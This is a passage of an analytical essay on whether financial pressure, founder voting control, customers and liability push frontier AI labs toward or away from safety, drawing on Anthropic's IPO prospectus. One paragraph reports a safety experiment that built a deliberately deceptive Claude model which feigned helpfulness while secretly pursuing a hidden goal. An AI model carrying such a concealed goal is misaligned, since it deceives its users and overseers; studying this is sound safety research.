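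Anthropic's prospectus can be used to quantify the pressure, though press accounts of its commitments range from about $450 billion to more than $900 billion. Reporters were reading different versions of the document. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* carried Reuters' account of a September draft, and Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New Prospectus Shows Revenue Is Growing Fast* carried the Wall Street Journal's account of an October draft. The first public version, of 26 October, left the overall total blank. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, used the partial figures in that version. MarketWatch made its own estimate, which IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) warns against treating as a measure of fixed debts. Anthropic published a total on 2 November and raised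 it slightly on 10 November.

| Amount | Account | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| About $450bn | Asianet Newsable | Cloud agreements over seven to ten years; the same draft had over $600bn of commitments in all |
| At least $518bn | CNA | Expected spending with six partners, about 80% of it fixed |
| $542bn to $567bn | Forlini | $417bn of agreements plus $125bn to $150bn of reserved capacity |
| Up to $807bn | IBTimes UK | MarketWatch's sum of firm and merely possible spending |
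| $900.9bn | EconoTimes | All purchase and lease obligations to 2045, mostly for computing |

The best figure for Anthropic's total commitments is $900.9 billion. It probably leaves out the reserved capacity, since Infobae reports that the nearly identical total of 2 November excluded Google chips worth $125 billion to $150 billion. If Anthropic takes those chips as planned, its commitments will pass $1 trillion. Of the $900.9 billion, $451.6 billion comes before the end of 2030. Its similarity to the Journal's $450 billion for cloud agreements is a coincidence.

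Not all of the money is fixed. In the 2 November version, $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion depended on conditions such as financing and permits, or on contracts that one side could end. The other $682 billion or so did not. The firmest commitments are $276.2 billion for Google, Amazon and Microsoft, which Anthropic owes even if it never uses the capacity, and about $161 billion of equipment leases through Broadcom, for a total of roughly $437 billion. Anthropic can end its contract with SpaceX, worth up to $120.5 billion, on 90 days' notice from March 2027. Even the fixed sums aren't due all at once. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, notes that Anthropic pays only as suppliers deliver the capacity, so a delay to a data centre also delays payment.

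Against this, Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). It made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. Over the nine months to September, its operating loss was about $1.3 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion. Its net loss for the period was $104 billion, but nearly all of that was an accounting charge. As the company's value rose, Anthropic had to record the increase in the value of its convertible notes as a loss.

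Anthropic has spent little of its investors' money. By June it had raised $141.1 billion since its founding and still held $131.7 billion, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*. Revenue from customers has covered nearly all of its costs so far. Its funding pressure comes from future purchases it has already agreed to make.

### How long a delay the money would cover

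Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the twelve months after September 2026, a little over half of the cash it had. If it sold nothing for a quarter, it would lose about $17 billion of revenue, or 13% of its cash. Postponing one model would cost far less, since customers would keep using the older ones. A lab in this position can afford to delay a model for several months, and its leaders would be hard to believe if they said it couldn't.

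A longer slowdown is harder to judge, but its effect can be estimated roughly. The listing and the private share sale added about $105 billion, which brings the cash to some $237 billion. If revenue then stayed at its third-quarter level of $68 billion a year until the end of 2030, Anthropic would take in another $288 billion. Cash and revenue together would exceed the $451.6 billion of obligations by about $74 billion, which would have to cover salaries, sales commissions and all other expenses for more than four years. The company would probably run short near the end of that period, with roughly $450 billion of later commitments still to pay. So the contracts force the company to grow over several years, but they don't explain why it would need to release a particular model in March rather than June.

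The contracts even make some kinds of caution cheaper. Anthropic must pay for most of its capacity whether or not it uses it, so cancelling a training run saves little cash but frees chips for other uses. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) calculates that serving customers took less than a third of the company's computing bill in the first half of 2026, with most of the rest going to training, research and internal use. Anthropic also says customers want more than it can supply. It could therefore postpone a training run, use some of the chips for safety tests and sell the remaining capacity to customers, which might raise its revenue in the short run.

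Defenders of the view can reply that labs aren't free to spend the cash on waiting. Investors provided it because they expected growth, and a lab that used it to fund a pause would find the next round much harder to raise. Anthropic has already warned that it may need more financing sooner than it expected. This reply is fair for a pause of a year or two but weak for a delay of two months, and most decisions about safety testing concern weeks or months. However, few companies have Anthropic's reserves, and a lab with six months of cash left would face the full pressure to raise capital.

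### OpenAI's postponed listing

In September 2026 OpenAI appeared to put safety ahead of raising capital, which a lab can't do according to the capital view. Altman told Fortune that the company wouldn't go public that year because it had to meet "what is going to be required for safety and alignment" (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). He also said of a listing that "we don't feel pressure on that" (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026, *OpenAI will not go public this year*).

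This is weaker evidence than it looks, because OpenAI had mostly settled on the delay by the time Altman mentioned safety. In June the company announced that it had filed confidentially for an IPO, with no date set, and The New York Times reported that it was leaning toward 2027. In August its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff that OpenAI would be a public company in 2027, or possibly sooner if business picked up. Financial Express' *Sam Altman calls 2026 an ‘ill-advised moment’ for OpenAI IPO, eyes 2027* (2026) quotes her as saying there was no hurry because the $122 billion raised in March "gives us flexibility".

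His reason may still be sincere. The summer's security incidents came after the June reports and could have turned a preference into a decision. But OpenAI's losses were also growing, which may have given it other reasons to keep its accounts private for another year. Unlike delaying a model, delaying a listing lost OpenAI no sales, and it could still raise money from private investors.

The episode does show that a lab with enough private money can choose when to go public. Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Rules Out OpenAI IPO in 2026* (2026) contrasts OpenAI with Anthropic, which continued with its own plans to go public while Amodei was calling for the industry to slow down.

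### Whether a listing adds to the pressure

Amodei suggested that going public had relieved pressure on Anthropic. One argument for this view is that Anthropic never has to repay the roughly $79 billion it received from the public sale, and the new shares carry no interest rate that rises when revenue disappoints. The company has said the money could give it more freedom in choosing equipment and sources of funding. That matters because Amazon and Google also resell its models and compete with it, and Anthropic has warned that their incentives "may not be fully aligned" with its own. A lab that can sell shares to millions of people depends less on any one backer. The new shareholders can't outvote the founders, so they have no direct way to force a faster release.

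Shareholders can still sell, and a lower share price makes it harder to raise capital and reduces the value of staff's shares. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50, 34% above the offer price. If they fell back to $83, raising another $10 billion would take about 120 million new shares instead of 90 million, and staff's shares would lose a quarter of their value. A private lab can explain a postponed model to a few dozen large investors in confidence, while a listed one has to publish quarterly results, where a gap in its releases will show up. OpenAI seemed to have something like this in mind in June, when it said that some of what it wanted to do was probably easier as a private company.

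Public shareholders may also be more willing to sue. Weiss thinks people overstate the danger that shareholders will sue directors for putting safety ahead of profit, partly because courts rarely second-guess a board that can point to the company's long-term interest. His other reason is that investors who sue founders damage their own reputations in Silicon Valley, but public shareholders have no such reputation to protect. Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation gives its directors a further defence, so a suit over a delayed model would probably fail, though it could still take up a lot of their time.

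One clear benefit of listing for outsiders is that the company has to disclose more. Before the prospectus, nobody outside Anthropic and its backers could have worked out how long it could afford to wait. OpenAI has no comparable public record, so Altman's statement that he feels no pressure is hard to check.

On balance, a listing seems to replace the pressure to raise enough money to survive with pressure to keep the share price up. For a lab short of cash, that would be a relief. Anthropic already had enough money to delay a model before it listed, so the listing gave it little extra freedom to make short delays, and its share price now shows publicly, every day, what caution costs shareholders. The pressure may be strongest around the dates when shareholders become free to sell. Most existing shareholders have to hold much of their stock for up to 180 days, until about the middle of May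 2027, and the founders for up to a year. If a worrying test result arrives that spring, thousands of employees will be waiting to sell while the company decides whether to announce a delay.

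## The view that committed founders in control can protect safety

Public investors couldn't force Anthropic to release a model that spring, because its founders can outvote them on almost anything shareholders decide. Some people think a frontier lab should work this way. They accept that personal wealth and the need for capital push a lab toward speed, so they want labs to be led by people who care about safety and have enough votes to refuse their investors. Anthropic's founders are the best-known advocates of this idea, and their company is its main test.

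### Why cautious people would build a frontier lab

The case starts from the belief that somebody will build very capable AI whether or not careful people take part. In a September 2026 essay quoted by NPR, Dario Amodei wrote that not building it either deprives humanity of the benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". If he is right, a careful engineer who stays out doesn't stop the work and leaves it to people who worry less.

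Some safety research also needs models close to the frontier. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* described a 2023 project by the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger to make a version of Claude that deceives people. The model would publicly aim to be helpful but privately aim to use the word "paperclip". Hubinger wanted to know whether the deception would survive standard training, which uses human ratings to steer a model's behaviour. Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan thought crude deception might disappear because it is inefficient. They had to build the model to find out, and the answer for a weak model might not hold for a stronger one.

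This is a good reason to give safety researchers access to the best models, but a weaker reason for them to found a company, since a lab could grant outsiders the same access. Supporters of this view can reply that outsiders need the lab's permission, and that only the people who run a lab can hold back its releases.

The founders also hoped to change how other labs behave. If a lab tests its models carefully and still sells well, customers and legislators can see that the two are compatible and ask other labs to do the same. Amodei describes the aim as making safety "something on which AI companies compete". Some practices have spread. Anthropic published a policy in September 2023 that tied its precautions to its models' capabilities, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their own versions within eight months. But it is easier for a rival to copy a policy document than to match a delay,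 and Anthropic itself weakened the policy in February 2026, when it dropped its promise to pause development if its safeguards fell short. Anthropic's arrival may also have made its rivals hurry, which would offset some of the benefit of its example.

Committed founders can protect safety only if investors can't replace them. With ordinary shares, Amodei would have had at most about 2% of the votes. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* reports that his stake is one of the smallest held by any founder and chief executive taking a company public in recent decades.

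### Five classes of shares

The founders solved this problem by separating votes from ownership. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the registration statement for its listing, sets out five classes of shares.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders, staff | One per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
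| F | Founder LLC, a company whose members are the seven co-founders | 50.1% of general votes | No |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |

There is only one Class F share. According to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, its weight adjusts at each vote, so it would still amount to 50.1% even if Anthropic issued billions of new shares. Each founder has one vote inside Founder LLC, and a majority usually decides how to use the share. If no majority forms, the share's votes generally split in the same proportions as those of the Class A holders.

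Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that any four founders can control the general vote. Together, those four would own less than 6% of the company. Amodei can't decide alone, and his colleagues can outvote him. The founders also vote their ordinary shares, which give each of them 1.6% of total voting power, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. If all seven agree, they cast about 61% of the vote.

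The founders have no vote on the four directors whom the trust elects. The founders and the Class A holders together choose the other three, two of whom are Amodei and his sister Daniela, who is Anthropic's president and chairs the board.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, reads the prospectus as distributing employees' special votes (Class E) almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. An employee who has pledged nothing would get few of these votes. The rule favours people who have promised to give up some of their gains, though they may still want the share price to rise.

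A founder who quits, dies or sells too many shares can lose her place in Founder LLC, according to The Straits Times, and the rules also allow removal for cause. A founder who resigns in protest over a safety decision may therefore give up the vote she could have used against it.

If fewer than three founders remain for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition begins, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. Anthropic then takes back the Class F and Class E shares without paying for them. Class A holders would decide general votes from then on, but the trust would keep its right to elect directors. A Reuters report carried by KSL adds that directors would then serve staggered three-year terms, which would slow any attempt to take over the company. Mowshowitz expects this to happen well after the date by which Anthropic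 anticipates AI far beyond human ability. If so, the founders will still be in charge when the decisions that worry people most are made.

### A dispute over delaying a model

Suppose that in April 2027 Anthropic's testers find that a finished model can plan attacks on hospital networks, and ask for two more months to fix it. Amodei would normally decide first, because management handles releases. If he grants the delay, shareholders can't reverse it. They can sell their shares or sue, but NDTV Profit reports that Anthropic has warned them it may delay or abandon opportunities to serve its public purpose.

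If Amodei wants to release the model on time, the board can stop him. It takes four of the seven votes to order a delay or replace him, and the trust's directors have four. The trustees themselves can't dismiss the chief executive or set the company's strategy, so if their directors side with him, they have to remove those directors and elect others. The model may be on sale before they finish, and nobody can undo an attack it has already helped to carry out.

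The directors also need to hear about the test result in time. Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, make up the board's safety and risk committee. Both have experience of large organisations, but they depend on Anthropic's staff to tell them what a model can do.

Founders who lose a fight with the board can still dissolve the trust if all seven of them agree and a majority of voting shareholders joins them. Their 50.1% would then presumably decide who fills the trust's four seats. If the Class F share counts toward the shareholder majority, that requirement adds nothing, because the founders already have a majority. However, Mowshowitz writes that the founders can overrule the trust together with the employees, and Roberto Tallarita, the Harvard law professor who warned of such an alliance, also envisions the two groups acting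 together. This suggests that the employees' special votes play a part.

The need for all seven founders to agree to dissolve the trust looks like the stronger safeguard, but its strength depends on how independently they decide. If each had an 80% chance of agreeing and decided independently, all seven would agree only about 21% of the time. But they came from OpenAI together and two of them are siblings, so they wouldn't decide independently, and a dispute serious enough to raise the question might well lead them all to the same decision.

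Directors who know that the founders can abolish their seats may settle for a shorter delay, even if the founders never carry out the threat. But a listed company can't dissolve its safety trust quietly, and the publicity would hurt Anthropic with customers and recruits who chose it for its caution, so the founders might prefer to wait two months.

After OpenAI's board crisis, investors and clients asked Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen at his company. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* reports that he told them it couldn't. He was probably too confident, because whatever the share structure, Anthropic's staff could threaten to leave, as OpenAI's did.

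Mowshowitz also doubts that the trust has the right members, because he thinks it looks like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety. Anthropic describes the trustees as having expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. They include Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve; Richard Fontaine, a national security specialist; and the trust's chair, Neil Shah, who comes from global health. Such trustees might well act if they learned that executives had hidden a test result, but they would find it harder to overrule founders who know the models better and sincerely believe that a release is safe.

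This view is still untested. Stavros Gadinis told NPR that the founders and the trust were aligned when Anthropic held back Mythos, so that decision doesn't show how a disagreement between them would end.

### What giving away 80% changes

The founders' pledge to give 80% of their equity to charity should make it easier for them to accept a delay. In the earlier example, a founder with a $20 billion stake lost $400 million when a delay cut the lab's value by 2%. With the pledge, she personally loses $80 million, and the other $320 million comes out of what she gives to charity.

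If the founder cares only about her own money and would lose only her shares in a disaster, the pledge leaves her threshold at 2 percentage points, because it cuts her losses from waiting and from a disaster by the same four fifths. The pledge lowers her threshold if she also weighs money against other things, such as her family's lives. The founder who put her total loss from a disaster at $400 billion needed a reduction of 0.1 percentage points before the pledge. After it, she would lose only $80 million of her own money by waiting, so she needs a reduction of about 0.02 points.

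But a donor has reasons to care about the other $320 million. One more billion would hardly change how a billionaire lives, but it might buy nearly as many malaria nets as the billion before it. So someone who takes her giving seriously may mind the loss more than a selfish owner of the same shares would. If she counts strangers' lives when she gives, she ought to count them when she releases a model too, and a disaster that cost the world $10 trillion would outweigh her charitable fund many times over. The pledge helps most if she weighs both the good her fund could do and the harm a release could cause. If she thinks only about her fund, she is under nearly as much pressure as before she made the pledge.

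The rules of Founder LLC also keep the founders' wealth in Anthropic's shares. Each founder sold 3,378,378 shares in the listing, according to Financial Express. Those shares were worth about $280 million at the offer price but made up only 1.4% of each founder's holding. A founder who sells too much loses their vote in the LLC, so they can't diversify widely and keep their full influence. The LLC therefore helps the founders resist investors, but it also helps preserve the concentrated fortunes that proponents of the wealth view warn about.

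Founders can give shares away and keep the votes. Amodei holds irrevocable proxies that let him vote 4.6 million shares belonging to donor-advised funds, charitable accounts whose donors recommend where the money goes. Those shares are a tiny part of the company, but a founder who gave away billions of dollars of shares on the same terms would lose little influence. Anthropic itself plans to commit 5% of its shares, worth roughly $70 billion at the offer price, to a public benefit fund, but Mowshowitz notes that this fund will hold Class N shares so that it doesn't vote.

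### The refusal of the Pentagon's terms

In early 2026 Anthropic's leaders refused the Pentagon's request for wider terms of use. The company had been supplying the US military and intelligence agencies since November 2024 through a partnership with Palantir, a contractor whose software the military uses in intelligence and targeting. NPR reports that Anthropic resisted the use of its technology for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Negotiations broke down in February, and the government designated the company a "supply chain risk to national security".

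The Pentagon contract was a small loss for Anthropic. Signed in July 2025, it was worth up to $200 million, less than 1% of the company's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. The designation was a greater danger because it could keep Claude out of work that other companies do for the military and make cautious customers look elsewhere. Nobody outside the company can say how many sales Anthropic lost as a result, but revenue more than doubled in the following quarter, so the loss didn't come close to threatening the business.

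Anthropic also had to fight the government in court. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026) lists a 27 August ruling by a federal court in California that the designation was unlawful retaliation, though that may not have ended the litigation. The founders couldn't have counted on such a ruling when they refused. They risked a long conflict with a government that buys their product and regulates their industry, which is good evidence that they will give up some business for a principle.

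This episode is weaker evidence for founder control. The Class F share didn't exist yet, and no investor is known to have tried to make the company accept the terms, so we can learn something about the founders' motives from it but little about whether they needed 50.1% of the votes to act on them.

Critics also question the founders' judgement about which military uses are acceptable and which aren't. Sarah Kreps, director of the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell, asked NPR how working with Palantir on targeting fits with the idea of AI for humanity. Anthropic's leaders made this judgement for everyone else with a stake in it.

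Anthropic's refusal didn't settle the terms for the rest of the industry. Within about a day, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon and said it contained similar limits. Anthropic's refusal may have helped to establish a standard if those limits are as firm as the ones it wanted, but if they are looser, the Pentagon simply found another supplier.

### Founder control at Meta and SpaceX

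Founders with very different aims have used dual-class shares. Anthropic's share structure borrows from those of Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the New York Times, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). At the Times, special shares let the family that has run the newspaper for generations elect most of the directors, which helps protect its journalism from investors.

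Meta's history shows that voting control lets a founder resist investors. Its virtual reality division lost $13.7 billion in 2022, while the company's share price collapsed and investors demanded cuts. Mark Zuckerberg laid off thousands of people but kept funding the division, which lost $16.1 billion the next year. A chief executive without his votes might have had to stop. A founder with the same control could presumably spend as much on safety against investors' wishes.

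Zuckerberg's control has also protected him from shareholders who wanted more caution. Activist investors tried for years to raise children's safety at Meta's annual meetings, but the company pushed back, and they could not have won without Zuckerberg's votes. The Straits Times reports that in August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety. At Meta, some investors wanted more safety than the founder did, whereas most arguments for founder control assume that investors want less.

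Musk's case is harder to classify because he has warned about AI for longer than almost anyone else who runs a lab. He helped found OpenAI in 2015, partly because he feared what Google might do with the technology. In March 2023 he signed an open letter asking labs to stop training their most powerful systems for six months, but he had incorporated xAI earlier that month. A founder's public warnings are therefore a poor guide to how he will use his votes, and no shareholder could stop Musk from using his votes at SpaceX to order a delay or to cancel one.

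A simple formula captures what control does. Let c be the founder's degree of control, from 0 to 1, and suppose that

length of a delay = c × the founder's preferred delay + (1 − c) × the investors' preferred delay.

If the founder wants a delay of eight weeks and the investors want two, raising the founder's control, c, from 0.5 to 0.9 lengthens the delay from 5 weeks to 7.4. If the founder wants no delay, the same increase shortens it from one week to less than two days. Control gives the founder's wishes more weight in the company's decisions, so it can make a lab safer only if the founder wants more safety than the investors do.

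The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) objects that Anthropic's shareholders must take it on faith that seven people will always do the right thing. The objection is fair, though those shareholders have more protection than Meta's or SpaceX's. Four founders have to agree before they can use the Class F share, and a trust that the founders can't easily remove elects most of the board. These safeguards protect the company if one founder has a change of heart. They help much less with mistakes that all seven share, and people who have worked together for so long are likely to share many.

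### When concern for safety is a reason to hurry

Founders who care about safety may still decide to go faster. Reuters' *Anthropic’s IPO pitch embraces AI’s promise and peril* identifies a paradox in the company's filing. Anthropic says it must make AI more powerful to make it safer, but more powerful systems are more likely to act in unexpected or dangerous ways. Mowshowitz finds that the company's business plan centers on having AI help build better AI, and that the company claims it will otherwise lose to its rivals. He concludes that Anthropic won't slow down alone, whatever Amodei has said about pacing the industry.

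An example with invented numbers shows how a careful founder could reach this position. She thinks the chance of disaster is 5% if her lab leads and 10% if a rival does, and she gives her lab a 60% chance of leading. The overall risk is 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 10% = 7%. A long delay would lower her own lab's risk to 4% but cut its chance of leading to 40%, raising the overall risk to 7.6%. She therefore decides against the delay on safety grounds.

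Now suppose she has misjudged the rival, and the risk if it leads is really 6%. The overall risk is then 5.4% without the delay and 5.2% with it, so she should have waited. Her decision depends on how much more dangerous she thinks the other lab is. Someone who left a competitor because she distrusted its approach, and whose fortune and reputation depend on her own lab doing well, is badly placed to judge that fairly. The founders' votes protect this judgement from investors as effectively as they protect a decision to delay. The trustees could still challenge it, but only if they knew enough about the rival's safety work to tell the founders they were wrong.

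## The view that customers and liability already reward safety

Some people think carelessness usually costs a lab more money than caution does, which would make founders' votes matter less. Businesses pay for models that follow instructions, and a lab whose model causes an accident loses customers and may have to compensate the victims. If they are right, even a lab that cares only about profit will spend heavily on safety.

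The argument comes from the economics of product safety. If buyers can tell how safe a product is, they pay less for a dangerous one or refuse to buy it. Accidents also damage the maker's reputation and invite lawsuits and regulation. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, applied this argument to AI in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They thought these incentives were weaker for AI companies than for most companies, partly because few customers can judge the safety of a complex model.

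### Why businesses pay for reliability

The labs' largest customers can judge models better than most customers can. International Business Times reports that more than 1,900 customers each paid Anthropic at least $1 million in the year to September 2026, and about 250 paid $10 million or more. A company that spends that much can test a model before signing a contract, and can switch to a competitor whose model makes fewer mistakes.

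Reliability matters more as models do more on their own, because an agent with access to a company's computers can do more damage than a chatbot, such as deleting the company's records. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* expects such failures to hurt investors through lawsuits, tighter regulation, security costs and lost trust among business customers. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* quotes a warning in Anthropic's prospectus that the company may have to withdraw or retrain released models "at significant expense".

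Some companies that sell AI products already buy insurance to reassure their business customers, who struggle to assess an unproven technology. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) describes several start-ups that provide this insurance. Trout works for one of them, but AI sellers would have little reason to buy the insurance if their customers didn't care about failures.

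### A model of one supplier and its buyers

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, October 2026) uses a mathematical model to show how this demand could reach the company that trains a language model. In it, one supplier sells access to a language model to several competing firms. The firms could be travel agencies that use it in a chatbot. The chatbot saves them money, but it sometimes gives travellers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, and the agency is fined or loses reputation as a result.

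The supplier first decides how much safety training to do. Each agency then negotiates a fee, decides how much safety training to add with its own data, and chooses how much business to take on. An agency's losses from accidents are A × b / K^β, where

- K is the total amount of safety data behind its chatbot;
- b is the cost of accidents per unit of business when the model has only basic safety training;
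- A measures how much the agency's profit falls when its costs rise;
- β measures how quickly more data reduces accidents.

If a batch of safety data costs the agency λ, its combined spending on accidents and data is lowest when

K = (β × A × b / λ)^(1/(1 + β)).

The agency buys whatever part of K the supplier hasn't already provided.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that accidents would cost each agency $400,000 with only basic training (A × b), that a batch of data costs $1,000, and that doubling the data halves the losses (β = 1). K is the square root of 400, or 20 batches, and the remaining accidents cost the agency $20,000. A 21st batch would cost $1,000 but prevent about $950 of losses, so the agency stops at 20.

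Competition makes the agencies buy more safety than they would choose as a group. An agency with more accidents than its rivals has higher costs and loses business to them. If all the agencies have equally many accidents, none gains on the others, and travellers pay part of the cost through higher prices. A rise in one firm's own costs therefore hurts it more than the same rise across the whole industry would, by a factor of

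(2 + γ(m − 2)) / (2 − γ),

where m is the number of firms and γ, between 0 and 1, measures how similar their products are. With six agencies and γ = 0.75, the factor is 4. If the agencies could agree on a common level, they would stop at 10 batches instead of 20, and each would be $5,000 better off.

Adding competitors doesn't always make the product safer. Each new agency takes business from the others, so each has less to lose from accidents and buys less safety data. But the supplier has more reason to invest when it has more customers to charge.

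In the basic model, the supplier pays nothing when an accident happens, but it gains from safety because it can charge more for a safer AI model. If its training replaces six of the 20 batches, each of the six agencies saves $6,000. With equal bargaining power and a flat subscription fee, the supplier gets half of the total savings, or $18,000.

But recovering half of the benefit may not cover the cost of training, even when the total benefit would. Suppose the supplier's data costs only $250 a batch but is less relevant to travel, so that 36 of its batches are as effective as six of an agency's own, and 144 are as effective as twelve. Going from 36 to 144 would cost the supplier $27,000 and save the agencies $36,000. The supplier would recover only $18,000 in fees, so it stops at 36.

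If the supplier charges by use, as labs usually do with large customers, it stops at about 19. A fee on each use raises an agency's running costs and makes the agency less competitive, so every extra dollar the supplier collects costs the agency about $1.39. The agencies therefore accept a smaller increase in the fee.

Tsoy expects competition among several suppliers to lower fees but leave investment about the same, provided that switching suppliers is costly. In this model safety takes money but no time, so the model leaves out the pressure found in models where labs race one another.

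### What audits, fines and subsidies change

The table compares policies using the same example, assuming that the fee is flat and that everyone still finds the chatbot worth using. It measures safety training in batches of an agency's own data, or the equivalent.

| Policy | From the supplier | Added by each agency | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 14 | 20 |
| Fines double the agencies' accident costs | 6 | 22 | 28 |
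| A subsidy halves the agencies' price of data | 3 | 25 | 28 |
| A subsidy halves the supplier's price of data | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Auditors require 144 batches from the supplier | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Auditors require a total of 30 for each chatbot | 6 | 24 | 30 |

Auditing or subsidising the supplier leaves the chatbot exactly as safe as before, because each agency buys less when the supplier provides more. The exception is an audit that requires more than 400 of the supplier's batches, which would have the same effect as 20 of an agency's own. Fines and rules for the finished chatbot make it safer, but they reduce profits. If they are too strict, firms may stop using the model or the supplier may leave the market. Tsoy also assumes perfect enforcement, which is hard to achieve when regulators have to measure the safety of a language model.

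In the model, making the supplier liable for accidents the agencies already pay for changes nothing, because the supplier raises its fees to match. Liability for harms that nobody was paying for can increase investment if training prevents most of them, but if training can't prevent them, the liability mainly makes the business less profitable, and investment may fall.

### Safety that customers don't pay for

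Tsoy explicitly leaves out catastrophic risks and considers smaller errors that become rarer with more training data. In the travel example, the agencies bear all the costs of these errors, so they will pay to prevent them. But if a criminal uses a model to shut down a hospital's computers, the hospital and its patients suffer. A travel agency using the same model loses nothing, so it has no financial reason to pay extra for a model that refuses to help the criminal.

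Customers' demands sometimes also protect other people. Askell and colleagues mention Volkswagen's 2018 recall of more than 8,000 cars that might have had faulty brakes. Drivers want good brakes to protect themselves, and pedestrians benefit too. A company that pays for an agent that won't delete its files also gets an agent that is less likely to damage other people's files by mistake. But these demands don't protect others from deliberate misuse, because a model that follows instructions perfectly will also follow a criminal's instructions.

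In 2026, Anthropic and its customers disputed a precaution of this second kind. Anthropic required businesses using its Mythos-class models to let it keep their data for 30 days. According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, the rule overrode agreements under which Anthropic stored no data, and customers couldn't opt out. Anthropic said it would use the data only for safety, including to catch new kinds of attack. Honest customers gave up some privacy, while much of the benefit went to people attackers might have targeted.

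In September, Anthropic backed away from its data retention requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1 (Willing, 2026, *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*). Customers had objected that they couldn't easily use the models with sensitive information, and OpenAI was already offering to store no data. The requirement may also have cost Anthropic sales. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (thezvi), Zvi Mowshowitz lists data retention among the company's problems in its weak third quarter.

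Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a replacement, designed with more than 100 customers, that keeps the data in cloud storage the customer controls. If it works, customers' resistance will have led to a better safeguard. But Anthropic planned to phase it in from later that autumn and let eligible customers go without data retention in the meantime. Its other safeguards presumably stayed in place, but for a few months it had a weaker means of catching attackers because customers didn't want the stronger one.

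### What a company can lose

Courts can make a lab pay for harm to people who aren't its customers. If the hospital sues and wins, the lab has a financial reason to prevent the next attack. But the hospital may have trouble proving that the lab was at fault, rather than the criminal or another company in between. Trout therefore favours no-fault liability for catastrophes, under which victims wouldn't need to prove negligence.

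Even then, the lab can pay only what it has. Anthropic had roughly $237 billion in cash after its listing. That would cover the damage from NotPetya, a destructive cyberattack in 2017 whose worldwide cost Trout puts at about $10 billion. He puts the cost of the coronavirus pandemic at roughly $16 trillion for the United States alone, which is more than any lab could pay.

Under limited liability, shareholders can lose the value of their shares, but victims generally can't claim the shareholders' homes or the money they made from shares already sold. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof if it has too little to pay what it owes its victims. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, treats being judgment-proof as one reason companies take too few precautions.

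A disaster that costs the world $2 trillion and one that costs $10 trillion would both wipe out the shareholders of a lab worth $1.4 trillion. A safeguard that turned the larger disaster into the smaller one would save the world $8 trillion but the shareholders nothing. Victims would probably collect much less than $1.4 trillion, because most of the lab's value is expected profit that the disaster would destroy. They might also have to share what was left with the lab's suppliers and lenders.

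Liability still restrains a rich lab more than a poor one. Anthropic's share sales gave it about $105 billion more to lose in court, which strengthens its reasons to prevent accidents costing tens or hundreds of billions of dollars. A lab close to bankruptcy has little left for victims to claim, so it has less to fear from a lawsuit.

Damage to the industry's reputation can also hurt a lab that did nothing wrong. In its prospectus, quoted in Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, Anthropic warned that a serious incident at any frontier lab could bring "sweeping regulatory responses". Every lab therefore has a reason to want the others to be careful. But a lab that pays for extra precautions shares the benefit with its competitors, so each would prefer that another lab pay for them.

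### Why insurance doesn't fill the gap

Insurance could make a lab pay today for the risk of a future disaster. An insurer that expected to pay for a catastrophe would charge a careless lab higher premiums and might refuse to cover the lab until it improved its safeguards. The insurer would also hold money in reserve for the victims.

Anthropic has warned investors that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may be able to cover a catastrophic incident, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*. OpenAI had already struggled to insure itself against much smaller claims. In October 2025 it had only about $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*, while it faced lawsuits that could cost billions.

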